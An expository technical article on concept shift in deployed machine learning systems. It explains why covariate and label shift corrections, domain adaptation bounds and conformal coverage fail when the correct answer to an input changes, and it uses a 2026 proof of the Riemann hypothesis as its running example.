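# Concept shift in deployed AI systems: when the correct response to an input changes

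## What do covariate and label shift methods assume, and what is concept shift?

Concept shift is a change in the correct response to an input. A machine learning system, such as a spam filter or a chatbot, learns from examples collected before a certain date, and its developers measure its error on further examples, the test data. After release, some inputs that look exactly like the old ones need a different answer, because a tax rule has changed or an office has a new holder. Statisticians distinguish this from covariate shift and label shift, two milder changes that have had working corrections for more than twenty years. These corrections adjust the error rate measured on the test data to estimate the rate in deployment, and they assume that one particular relation between inputs and correct responses stays the same.

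Some notation makes the premise exact. Write x for the input, meaning everything the system has in front of it before it responds, and y for the correct response (or label), meaning the answer, verdict or action that counts as right when someone judges it. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of meeting a particular input together with a particular correct response. It splits in two ways:

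P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x) = P(y) × P(x|y)

P(x) is the distribution of inputs, and P(y) is the frequency of each correct response. P(y|x) and P(x|y) are conditional distributions. The first gives the probability of each response for a known input, and the second gives the probability of each input for a known response. In a clinic, P(y|x) includes the probability that a patient who coughs has pneumonia, and P(x|y) includes the probability that a patient with pneumonia coughs.

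Developers compute a test score by choosing a loss, such as 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and averaging it over the test examples. If deployment follows the same joint distribution, that average is an unbiased estimate of the error users will meet. If the joint distribution has changed, the estimate is biased (Liu and Guo, 2026, *Learning under Target Shift*), and nothing in the test data limits the size of the bias. A yes-or-no classifier with a perfect test score would be wrong every time if all the correct answers had flipped. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) say that detecting and correcting shift with old labelled data and new unlabelled data is impossible without assumptions about how the joint distribution changes, so a method has to assume that something stays fixed.

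### Covariate shift

"Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(x), changes while P(y|x) stays the same. The term goes back to Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Sample surveys were one of the cases he had in mind. People who answer a survey differ from the whole population, so the analyst gives more weight to the kinds of people who are underrepresented in the sample.

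The same trick corrects a test score. Give each test example the importance weight

w(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_test(x)

and the following holds:

deployment error = sum over all x and y of p_deploy(x) × P(y|x) × loss

= sum over all x and y of p_test(x) × P(y|x) × w(x) × loss

= average over the test data of w(x) × loss

The second line only multiplies and divides by p_test(x), leaving P(y|x) unchanged. P(y|x) has no subscript for test or deployment because the covariate shift assumption is that it is the same in both.

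Suppose a chatbot gets 2% of English questions wrong and 20% of Welsh ones, and that the test data are 90% English and 10% Welsh. The test error is 3.8%. If half of the questions in deployment are Welsh, the weights are about 0.56 for English examples and 5 for Welsh ones, and the weighted average is 11%, the correct error rate for deployment. The method is attractive because we can estimate w(x) by comparing old inputs with new ones, without marking any new answers.

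Weighting requires overlap, meaning that every input that occurs in deployment must have had some chance of appearing in the test data. If the test set contained no Welsh, there would be no Welsh examples to weight. When overlap is thin, a few examples get enormous weights and dominate the average. Research continues on weights with no upper limit, for instance in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026).

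The inputs to language models change. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) fine-tuned 81 smaller models on real user prompts to OpenAI's models and the replies, with each model's data drawn from one time period, user group or region. They then compared each model with one whose training data matched the test setting. The mismatched model lost 73% of the comparisons on average. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the figure may not hold for much larger ones. Seegmiller and Preum classify the change as covariate shift, but they measured only the change in prompts, so they assumed rather than showed that P(y|x) stayed fixed.

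### Label shift

Lipton and colleagues begin with a clinic that trains a pneumonia classifier in August on chest X-rays, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the same classifier flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, so P(x|y) has not moved. What has moved is P(y), the share of patients who are ill. This is label shift, and using the other way of splitting the joint distribution gives weights that depend on the response alone:

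w(y) = p_deploy(y) / p_test(y)

The average of w(y) × loss over the test data again equals the deployment error, provided that every response that occurs in deployment also occurs in the test data.

Lipton and colleagues estimate w(y) without the true diagnoses for January, which the clinic does not yet have. They use the old labelled data to calculate how often the classifier makes each prediction for each true condition. Because P(x|y) is fixed, those rates still hold in January. The share of January patients who receive each prediction is therefore an average of those rates, weighted by the unknown proportion of patients with each condition. Solving a set of linear equations gives these proportions, as long as the classifier has some ability to tell the conditions apart.

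Label shift does change P(y|x). A cough in the middle of an outbreak is stronger evidence of pneumonia than a cough in August. But the new label frequencies fully determine the change. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the rule:

new P(y|x) = w(y) × old P(y|x), divided by the sum of the same product over all possible responses

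If 1% of patients with a cough had pneumonia when 0.1% of all patients had it, about 35% of patients with the same cough would have it when 5% of all patients do. The correction works well when its premise holds. In one simulation, Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on two equally common classes and tested it on data in which one class made up 10%. Accuracy was 90.1% without adjustment, 93.6% with class frequencies estimated from the unlabelled test data, and 94.0% with the true frequencies.

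Covariate shift methods assume that P(y|x) stays fixed, and label shift methods assume that P(x|y) does, so a practitioner has to choose which assumption to rely on. Someone who treated the January outbreak as covariate shift would leave the 1% unchanged. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, base the choice on cause and effect. Diseases cause symptoms, so diagnosis suits label shift, whereas a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, so fraud detection suits covariate shift. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, doubt that this helps much, because in many real tasks some inputs cause the response, others result from it, and others only share a cause with it. Their doubt seems right for a chatbot, whose users can type anything.

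### Concept shift

Under concept shift, the correct response to the same input changes in a way that new label frequencies alone do not explain. The rule from Saerens and colleagues distinguishes this from label shift. Label shift multiplies the odds of one response against another by the same number at every input, while under concept shift the multiplier varies from input to input.

Webb and colleagues give an example of how these methods fail. A factory makes products a and b in equal numbers, and 10% of each are defective. Engineers then improve product a, which lowers its defect rate to 5%, while b's stays at 10%. The mix of products has not changed, so every covariate weight equals 1 and the covariate method still predicts 10% for both. The overall defect rate has dropped to 7.5%, and using that figure in the label shift rule gives 7.5% for both products, which is correct for the factory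 as a whole but wrong for each product. P(y|x) has changed for product a, and P(x|y) has also changed, because a's share of the defects has fallen from half to a third.

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The correct answer to "Has the Riemann hypothesis been proved?" was no until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem was the standard statement of the hypothesis. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that further checks, including one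 with an independently written proof checker, finished without errors. The correct answer to the same question is now yes.

Suppose a model has a knowledge cutoff in the summer of 2026, so its training data contain nothing later, and its test set is from the same summer. In the test set, the question has the label "no". The model answers no, so its loss on that item is 0. By December the correct answer is yes, but the model still answers no, so its loss is 1.

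Covariate weighting cannot detect this. Perhaps a hundred times as many people ask the question in December, so the item gets a weight of 100, but 100 × 0 is still 0. Label weighting cannot detect it either, because it multiplies the same 0 by the ratio for "no" answers. Using the weights in training is slightly worse, because the training data pair this question only with "no", so a larger weight reinforces the old answer.

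One could also try to adjust the model's outputs with the label shift rule. If the model gives "yes" a probability of zero, multiplication leaves it at zero. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.1%, flipping the answer requires multiplying the odds by more than 999, and the rule applies the same multiplier to every yes-or-no question. The model would then also answer that open conjectures have been proved, wherever it had given "yes" a similar probability.

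Even perfect knowledge of both distributions would not fix the estimate. The most general importance weight, which Liu and Guo give before adding any assumption, is p_deploy(x, y) / p_test(x, y), a ratio for each pair of input and response. In December, this weight is 0 for the question paired with "no", which correctly removes the outdated item. But the estimate needs the question paired with "yes", which had probability zero in the test data. This means overlap fails at the level of pairs, and *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) explicitly states overlap as a condition for importance weighting. The new answer has to come from outside the old data, unless the date is counted as part of the input, which has its own drawbacks.

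Moreno-Torres and colleagues call concept shift the hardest of the shifts that researchers had tackled. Yet for problems in which the input determines the response, their formal definition covers only an easier version, where P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays constant. They set aside the case in which both change at once because they considered it rarer and impossible to solve. I would expect that case to be common for a chatbot open to the public, because news that changes an answer also prompts people to ask the question.

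### Patterns over time, and the names for them

Concept shift that unfolds over time is usually called concept drift. Webb and colleagues describe how it unfolds using a distance between the distributions at two moments. Drift is sudden (they say abrupt) if the transition from one stable state to the next takes no longer than a short period that the analyst chooses. It is gradual if the change within every short window of the transition is small. Their example is card fraud, which changes bit by bit as customers receive cards with chips. Drift is recurring if an earlier state comes back, as when a shop holds the same one-day sale several times a year, so the old model is worth keeping. The drift rate measures how fast the relation is changing. In an older and simpler version, which Webb and colleagues trace to Bartlett and colleagues (2000), it is the probability that the correct response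 to an input differs from one time step to the next.

The answer about the Riemann hypothesis changed suddenly, within a day or so, and the change affected only that question, its paraphrases and whatever depends on them. Webb and colleagues call this kind of limited change subconcept drift, as opposed to full-concept drift, in which P(y|x) changes for every input. A change this narrow barely changes the average error rate, even when the model gets the affected question wrong every time.

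Many writers also distinguish "real" drift, a change in P(y|x), from "virtual" drift, a change in P(x) alone. Label shift generally counts as real drift under these definitions, but reweighting can correct for it, so the narrower definition of concept shift is more useful here.

The literature uses these terms inconsistently, so it helps to check each paper's definitions. Webb and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in P(x, y), including covariate shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found a paper that defined covariate shift as a change in P(y|x), which most authors hold fixed. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines concept or semantic shift as a change in P(y|x) but uses the term mainly for new classes that appear after training, such as a fox shown to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. "Conditional shift" is also ambiguous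 because it doesn't specify which conditional distribution has changed.

Correct responses change for several reasons, and four matter most for deployed AI systems. Facts change, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis. Rules and norms change, so a tax return that complied with last year's law may break this year's. Adversaries change what an input means, as when fraudsters learn to imitate honest customers' purchases. A system's own output can also change the correct answer, as when a forecast of heavy traffic on one road sends drivers to another.

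## What happens to the guarantees when the correct answer changes?

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and gets 2% of the test prompts wrong. After release, users send the same mix of prompts as in the test, but the correct answer has flipped on 10% of them. If the model's mistakes were spread evenly across all prompts, it used to get 2% of the flipped prompts wrong. It now gets the other 98% of them wrong, because an answer that was right before the flip is wrong after it.

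true error = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 11.6%

The mix of prompts has not changed, so every covariate weight equals 1 and the corrected estimate is still 2%. If the old mistakes were not spread evenly across the prompts, the true error could be anywhere from 8% to 12%. It would be 8% if all the old mistakes were on prompts whose correct answer flipped, which makes those old answers right, and 12% if none were. The estimate is therefore too low by a factor of at least four.

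If e is the test error, q is the share of prompts whose correct answer flipped, and mistakes are spread evenly across prompts, the true error is q + (1 − 2q) × e. Here q is 10%, so the true error is 10% + 0.8 × e. Halving the test error to 1% would lower the true error only to 10.8%, and reducing it to zero would still leave a true error of 10%.

A test with outdated answers can rank the worse model higher. By the same arithmetic, a newer model that has learned the new answers and gets 2% of them wrong would have an error rate of 11.6% on the old test. A developer who relied on that test would keep the older model, even though it is now wrong more often.

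### The domain adaptation bound

Domain adaptation is the study of learning from one distribution, the source, in order to predict on another, the target. Its best-known guarantee comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still uses it as the way into the subject. For any classifier h in the class that the learner can choose from,

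target error of h ≤ source error of h + d/2 + λ

plus a term for sampling error that shrinks as the samples grow.

The divergence d compares the source and target inputs. Two classifiers may disagree more often on one set of inputs than on the other, and d is twice the largest such gap in disagreement rates over all pairs of classifiers in the class. Calculating d requires only the inputs, not the correct answers. The last term, λ, is the smallest joint error, which is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any one classifier in the class can reach.

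To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that reaches λ. Wherever h is wrong on the target, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their disagreement rate on target inputs. By the definition of d, that rate is at most d/2 higher than their disagreement rate on source inputs. On source inputs, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, since the source and target errors of h* sum to λ.

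In the example, the inputs have not changed, so d is 0. To find λ, consider a prompt whose answer has flipped. A classifier gives it one answer, which is right under one rule and wrong under the other. Every flipped prompt therefore adds its full probability to the sum of the two errors, whichever classifier we try:

source error of h + target error of h ≥ q, so λ ≥ q

A classifier that is right on all the other prompts reaches q exactly. If the class contains such a classifier, λ is 10% and the bound is 2% + 0 + 10% = 12%, just above the true error of 11.6%. So the theorem still holds under concept shift, and the bound is nearly exact in this case, but the developer cannot calculate λ.

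### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal λ

Suppose that in one situation nothing has changed since the test, and in another 10% of the correct answers have flipped. The developer has the old test data with correct answers and a log of new prompts without them. Both datasets have the same distribution in the two situations, so no calculation on them can tell the situations apart, however many new prompts the developer collects. Yet λ could be 0 in the first situation and is at least 10% in the second.

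Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, found a term of this kind in most of the bounds they reviewed. They call it non-estimable and note that measuring it usually takes at least some labelled target data. With such labels, the bound also gives a minimum value for λ. A developer who marked enough new answers to measure the 11.6% would know that λ is at least 11.6% − 2% = 9.6%. Monitoring without labels can still detect some changes, but only those that affect the inputs or the outputs.

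The same reasoning limits retraining. Any algorithm that adapts a model using only these data must produce the same classifier in both situations. The classifier's error rates in the two situations add up to at least 10%, so it gets at least 5% of prompts wrong in one of them.

### The impossibility theorems

These difficulties remain even when P(y|x) is fixed, as Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. Their learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples, and they consider three assumptions: covariate shift, a small divergence d and a small λ. Covariate shift combined with only one of the other two assumptions is not enough to guarantee success. In either case, for every learner and every sample size, there is a way of labelling the inputs that gives the learner at least a 50% chance of a target error of 50%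 or more. A small divergence together with a small λ is enough, and the covariate shift assumption is then unnecessary.

The construction for small divergence uses a fine grid of points. The source inputs are the odd-numbered points, all labeled 0, and the target inputs are the even-numbered points. The two sets interleave so closely that simple classifiers cannot separate them, so the divergence is tiny. Covariate shift holds trivially because no input occurs in both sets, so no input changes its label. But the even-numbered points could be all labeled 0 or all labeled 1, and the learner's data would be the same either way. Whatever classifier the learner picks, its error rates on the target inputs in these two cases add up to 1.

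The theorems show that the premise that the conditional stays fixed, which many correction methods treat as the main thing to get right, does not give a guarantee by itself. They concern the worst case, however, and real tasks are seldom that difficult. The lack of overlap between source and target in these examples is a less serious limitation. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues left overlap out for simplicity, and they note that giving each missing point a very small probability would formally restore it without changing the results.

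The same paper has a pair of examples in which reweighting the training data goes from very helpful to disastrous. Here they are with round numbers:

- Source inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1. The correct answer is 1 up to 0.7, 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and 1 again above 0.9.
- The learner can only choose a cut-off, answering 1 below it and 0 above it. The best cut-off for the source is 0.7, which is wrong on 10% of inputs.
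- All target inputs lie above 0.9.

If the correct answer above 0.9 is still 1, the unweighted learner's cut-off of 0.7 gets every target input wrong. Reweighting gives all the weight to source examples above 0.9, which moves the cut-off up and gets almost every target input right. If the correct answer above 0.9 has changed to 0, which is concept shift, the unweighted learner gets every target input right and the reweighted one gets almost every one wrong. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so reweighting can make its predictions worse when the premise fails.

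*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019) surveys the methods and reaches a similar conclusion, that every adaptive classifier fails on some problem.

### Aligning the features

A popular family of methods is designed to reduce the divergence by changing how the network represents its inputs. In domain-adversarial training, one part of the network learns features useful for the task, while a second part learns to predict from those features whether an input came from the source or the target. The first part is also trained to make that prediction less accurate. If this succeeds completely, the divergence between the source and target features is zero.

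Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example in which matching the source and target features backfires. The source inputs lie evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct answer is 1 above −1/2. The target inputs lie evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct answer is 1 below 3/2. A classifier that answers 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no mistakes on either, so λ is 0. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, so the features match perfectly. But the correct answer is now 1 above 1/2 for the source and 1 below 1/2 for the target. At every point, any classifier is wrong for exactly one of the two, so its source and target errors add up to 1, and a classifier that makes no mistakes on the source has a target error of 100%.

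The original inputs had no concept shift, since one rule covered both sets. The alignment created it by deleting the information that distinguished source from target. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly warns that the identity of the domain may carry information about the label. Leaving the date out of a prompt can create concept shift in the same way.

Zhao and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the joint error, which Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) extended to any number of classes in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*. With perfectly aligned features and no source error, the target error is at least half the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the old and new label frequencies. This result is important for label shift but misses a lot of concept shift.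 If the flips in our example run equally in both directions, the label frequencies stay the same and the limit is 0, even though no classifier can get its joint error below 10%.

Another of their results avoids λ. It bounds the difference between source and target error using two quantities. The first is the change in label frequencies multiplied by the model's worst error rate on any class. The second is the conditional error gap, which is the largest change in how often the model gives a particular wrong answer for a particular correct one. In a yes-or-no task, the bound counts this gap twice. With flips in both directions, the first quantity is zero and the conditional error gap is 11.6% − 2% = 9.6%. The bound is therefore 19.2%, against an actual difference of 9.6%. It is valid, but the developer needs correct answers from the target to measure the conditional error gap, just as with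 λ.

### Label shift estimation

The estimator from Lipton and colleagues, which recovers the new label frequencies from the model's predictions, also finds nothing wrong. Take 1,000 test prompts, with 500 correct answers of each kind, and let the model err on 2% of each. It answers yes 500 times, of which 490 are right and 10 are wrong. After the flip, the same model receives the same mix of prompts, so it still answers yes 500 times in 1,000. The estimator looks for the share s of prompts with the correct answer yes that would produce this result:

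0.98 × s + 0.02 × (1 − s) = 0.5

The solution is s = 0.5, as before. Both label weights equal 1, and the corrected error is again 2%.

If the flips ran equally in both directions, the estimated 50% share of yes answers is correct but does not help. If all 100 flips went from no to yes, the true share is 60%, so the estimator gets the share wrong too. Even using the true share would not correct the error estimate. The weights would be 1.2 for yes and 0.8 for no, and since the model erred on 2% of each kind in the test, the weighted error would still be 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 2% = 2%.

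Two of the method's conditions hold here. Both answers occur in the old data, and the confusion matrix, the table of how often the model gives each answer for each correct answer, is invertible. The condition that P(x|y) stays fixed fails, because prompts whose correct answer was "no" now have the correct answer "yes". The developer can check the matrix before release, but needs new labels to check P(x|y).

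Lipton and colleagues also built a statistical test on the same idea. When all the conditions hold, the label frequencies have changed if and only if the distribution of the model's predictions has changed. A fixed model on a fixed mix of prompts always produces the same distribution of predictions, so here the test has no power to detect the flips. A larger sample makes this worse in one respect, because their error bound shrinks and the developer becomes more confident in weights of 1 and an error of 2%.

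### Conformal coverage

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, with a guarantee about coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the correct answer. To get 90% coverage, the developer takes labelled calibration examples, scores how badly the correct answer to each fits the model's output, and finds the cut-off that about 90% of the scores fall below. For a new input, the set contains every answer that scores below the cut-off. The guarantee holds for any model, however inaccurate, provided that the new cases and the calibration examples come from the same distribution.

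Suppose a weaker model is right on 90% of yes-or-no prompts, and each calibrated set contains one answer. The correct answers then flip on 10% of prompts, spread evenly as before. Coverage is still 90% on the unflipped prompts. On the flipped prompts, a set contains the correct answer only if it contained the wrong one before the flip, so coverage is 10%.

new coverage = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

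The eight-point loss in coverage is very uneven. Someone who asks about a matter that has changed gets sets labeled as having 90% coverage when they have only 10%. Sets containing both yes and no would still include the correct answer after any flip, but they would give the user no information.

Weighted versions of the method do not help. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) estimates label weights with Lipton and colleagues' estimator by default, but users can substitute another. In this example, the model's predictions have not changed, so the weights are all 1 and the sets stay the same. Adaptive conformal methods, which adjust the sets after each mistake, can recover the average coverage, but they need ongoing access to the correct answers.

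### When more training data makes things worse

More data normally makes a model better, or at least no worse. In *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (2024; NeurIPS 2025), Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn worked out when this stops being true for ridge regression, a form of linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. During training, the response is a weighted sum of the input features plus noise, with coefficient vector β. At test time, the inputs have the same distribution but the coefficients are different. Nguyen and colleagues solved the case in which the numbers of examples and features both grow without limit at a fixed ratio. They set the penalty to its best value for the training coefficients, which rules out other known reasons why extra data can hurt.

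When all features have the same variance, two numbers describe the shift: κ, the length of the new coefficient vector divided by the length of the old one, and θ, the angle between the two. It is enough to compare the extremes. With no data, the penalty sets every coefficient to zero and the model always predicts zero. With unlimited data, it learns the old coefficients exactly. The expected squared errors, leaving out noise and dividing by the squared length of β, are

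no data: κ²

unlimited data: 1 − 2κ cos θ + κ²

Unlimited old data gives a lower error than no data only if κ cos θ is greater than 1/2, which Nguyen and colleagues call weak concept shift. Below 1/2 the shift is strong, and any amount of old data does harm because the error rises steadily as data is added. For example, if every coefficient shrinks to 30% of its old value, the error is 0.09 with no data and 0.49 with unlimited old data. If the coefficient vector changes direction but not length, the shift becomes strong once the angle exceeds 60 degrees. If some features keep their effect and the rest lose theirs, the shift becomes strong when fewer than half keep it. Noise affects how fast the error changes with more data, but not the boundary between weak and strong shift.

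When features differ in variance, adding training data can reduce the error and then increase it, or increase it and then reduce it. This happens because a model learns the effects of high-variance features first and needs more data to learn those of low-variance features. The first pattern occurs when the shift affects the low-variance features, and the second when it affects the high-variance ones. A developer who measures the error over only part of the range could easily draw the wrong conclusion about whether more data helps.

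Nguyen and colleagues then tested the theory on small transformers, the type of network behind language models. They trained eight-layer transformers to do regression from examples in the prompt, using about a million tasks with 32 features each. In the concept shift tests, the examples in the prompt followed the old coefficients and the correct answer to the final query followed the new ones. The errors closely matched the theory. More examples in the prompt improved the answer under weak shift and worsened it under strong shift. In deployed systems, outdated examples can come from the prompt as well as from the training data.

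They found a similar pattern in classifying images of handwritten digits and clothing. They shuffled the low-variance features between test images, so that these features no longer carried information about the label. When few informative features were left, classifiers with more training data did worse. This is weaker evidence, because shuffling also creates combinations of features that the original images did not have, so more than P(y|x) changes.

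The regression results may not fully carry over to a frontier model, because they apply when the shift affects a large part of what the model has learned, and the changes in the opening example affect only 10% of prompts. A model that had learned the old answers perfectly would be wrong on 10% of all prompts, compared with 50% for guessing, so old data are still well worth having. On the flipped prompts alone, however, that model would be wrong every time, while guessing would be wrong half the time.

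## Is the answer changing, or is part of the input missing?

All of these losses assume that one input had two correct answers at different times, but a critic can deny this. Someone who asked in October 2026 whether the Riemann hypothesis had been proved was asking about mathematics as of that month, and so is someone who asks in December. On this view, the two questions are different inputs with the same wording, and each has only ever had one correct answer. The answer seems to change because the test recorded the wording but not the date. If the input also includes whatever the answer depends on, such as the date or the rule in force, P(y|x) is fixed again.

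If the critic is right, concept shift is really covariate shift, for which corrections exist. This explanation fits some cases perfectly. *Analysis of Drifting Features* (Hinder, Jakob and Hammer, 2020) describes a closed cylinder of gas with a thermometer and a pressure gauge. As someone heats the cylinder, the pressure readings drift upwards. An observer who records only pressure sees a changing distribution, but recording temperature as well would show that the pressure at any given temperature stays the same.

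### Hidden contexts and dated data

Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, already explained drift as the result of context missing from the input. In their examples, "mild weather" means different things in Siberia and Central Africa, and Beatles fans and Depeche Mode fans disagreed about which haircuts were fashionable. In a more practical example, a program that moved work between computers in a cluster used queue lengths to decide whether a machine was overloaded. The right decision also depended on the mix of disk and processor work, which the program did not measure.

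Their algorithms learned from a window of recent examples, shortened the window when accuracy fell, and stored old rules in case an earlier context returned, but they did not try to identify the context. *Extracting Hidden Context* went further by grouping past examples into periods with a stable context, each with its own rule. Read (2018), in *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series*, included the context in the notation as P(y|x, C), where C is an unobserved variable for the current concept. Read sees no technical difference between tracking a concept and modelling the state of a system. Engineers usually call something a state if they want to model it, as with the weather, and drift if they only want to adapt to it, as with a sensor wearing out.

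Hinder, Artelt and Hammer (2019) state the idea exactly in *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains*. They attach to every example its arrival time t and treat t as random too, so they first draw a time and then draw an example from the distribution at that time. They proved that drift occurs exactly when data and time are statistically dependent. If the two are independent, examples from any period have the same distribution as examples from the whole record, which is what having no drift means.

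P(y|x) likewise changes over time if and only if y still depends on the time t once x is known. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) includes this result, but evidently misprints "dependence" as "independence". Suppose a log contains the Riemann question many times, half of them before the proof and half after. Over the whole log, P(yes|x) is 50%. When the date is also given, the probability is 0% before the proof and 100% after.

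The dated examples (x, y, t) then all come from one distribution, so the usual theory for independent, identically distributed data applies to them. This supports the critic's argument. A developer who shuffled a dated log for 2026 and held out a random tenth for testing would get an unbiased error estimate for the rest of the log, including the questions whose answers changed halfway through the year.

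Deployment, however, comes after the log and is not a random part of it. The 2019 paper's definition of drift deliberately ignores any time that has no chance of being sampled, since nobody would observe a difference there. That excludes every date after the log ends, so the theorem applies only to the period of the log.

### With the prompt text alone

Whether the critic is right about a deployed system depends on what counts as x. If x is only the wording of the prompt, the conditional probability changes. P(yes|x) for the Riemann question went from 0 to 1 in November 2026, and the previous section applies in full.

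For some systems, it is accurate to define the input as only what the system receives, though a critic may call this too narrow. If a chatbot receives a question with no date or search results, the date is not part of its input, even if it explains why the answer was wrong. In a test set that stores only prompts and reference answers, the input is likewise just the prompt.

### With the date, the rules and retrieved documents

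Suppose the developer now puts the date in every prompt. The question asked in August and the question asked in December are different inputs, neither of which ever changes its answer, so the covariate shift assumption holds. The importance weight is

w(x, t) = p_deploy(x, t) / p_test(x, t)

A test set from August contains no December dates, so the weight for every December question has a denominator of 0 and is undefined. Adding the date to the input doesn't restore overlap, which now fails for the question itself rather than for the pair of the question and its new answer. With or without the date, the test data contain no information about what is true in December, just as the odd-numbered points in Ben-David and colleagues' grid gave no information about the even-numbered ones.

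This trade-off also arises in medical and social research that compares people who received a treatment with people who did not. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, point out that recording more about each person makes it more plausible that nothing relevant is missing, but also makes overlap harder to satisfy. They study strict overlap, which requires the chance of treatment to lie between η and 1 − η for every kind of person, for some η above zero. Under that condition, no classifier can use the recorded characteristics to predict treatment with accuracy above 1 − η. If the two groups are instead test data and deployment data, a recorded date identifies the right group every time, so the accuracy is 100% and strict overlap fails for every η above zero.

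A model could still learn how answers depend on the date and extrapolate, which works when the change follows a known pattern. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines concept drift as unforeseeable change, and treats hotter summers and colder winters as part of the concept. In an example from *Prospective Learning* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024), the correct response is 1 with probability 20% at odd time steps and 80% at even ones. A learner that ignores time has an error rate of 50%, however much data it has, while one that takes time as an input can reach the minimum of 20%.

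De Silva and colleagues also proved a general guarantee for learners of this kind. The guarantee holds if the world can change in only a finite family of ways, the learner's set of time-dependent predictors includes some that come close enough to the best one, and average losses on past data come to match long-run future losses. They note that some families of processes cannot be learned to this standard.

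Bai, Shuai and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective Learning in Retrospect*, showed that performance depends heavily on guessing the right kind of pattern. They gave small neural networks the time either as sines and cosines or as powers, such as t, t² and t³. In one artificial task the labels swapped every 10 steps, and in the other the task moved steadily in one direction. Sines and cosines did best on the swapping task. Powers did best on the steadily moving task but poorly on the swapping one. The networks relied on an assumption about the form of the change, where ordinary reweighting relies on overlap between old and new inputs.

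Many assumptions about how an answer changes over time can fit the same past data. *Training for the Future* (2021) warns that with few distinct training dates, a moderately complex model tends to fit the past perfectly and then fail on later dates. The paper proposes making the model's predictions change smoothly with time, which suits slow trends but not sudden changes such as the proof of a theorem. The answer to "Has the Riemann hypothesis been proved?" had been no on every date since 1859, so almost any model fitted to that record would have predicted no for December 2026.

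*Trouble With Time* (2026) illustrates how strongly a model can remain tied to its training period. A model trained on computer files first seen between September 2023 and September 2024 estimated when other files had first been seen. All but six of the 539,869 test files were first seen after the training period, but only 51,061 of the model's estimates (about 9%) fell after it. This is only an analogy, because the date was the model's output rather than its input.

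Retrieved documents are more useful than a date because they can contain the news itself. If the prompt includes the Lean community's certification of the proof, the model can get the answer from it. Retrieval makes the conditional steadier, but it can still change. Before November 2026, a web page announcing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was almost certainly mistaken. A page with much the same wording may now be right, so P(yes | question, page announcing a proof) has gone up.

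Adding information can also create concept shift. In their work on drifting features, Hinder and colleagues show that either adding or removing a feature can make conditional drift disappear. If removing a feature eliminates the drift, adding it back restores the drift. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a harbour raises a flag when it rains, then reverses its policy and raises the flag on dry days. The overall chance of rain stays at 50%, but the chance of rain given a raised flag falls from 100% to 0%. A system that predicts rain therefore faces concept shift only if it uses the flag as an input.

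### With the full state of the world

The critic can go further and add a complete state s to the input, containing every fact, every law, and the standards by which people judge the answer. P(y|x, s) is then fixed almost by definition. If the same question in the same state had two different correct answers, the critic would say that the description of the state had left something out, so no observation could count against the claim.

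For the Riemann question, the rule is to answer yes if the state s contains a valid, checked proof and no otherwise. This rule has not changed since August, and everyone already knew it, but it does not help a system that cannot tell which state it is in.

No system observes s in full. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, separate two cases that look alike in the data:

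- An unobserved cause changes. Sicker patients are more likely to receive a certain treatment and less likely to recover. If the severity of cases changes, the observed link between treatment and recovery changes, although the treatment works as before.
- The mechanism changes. A patient who takes a drug for a long time becomes resistant, so the same dose has less effect.

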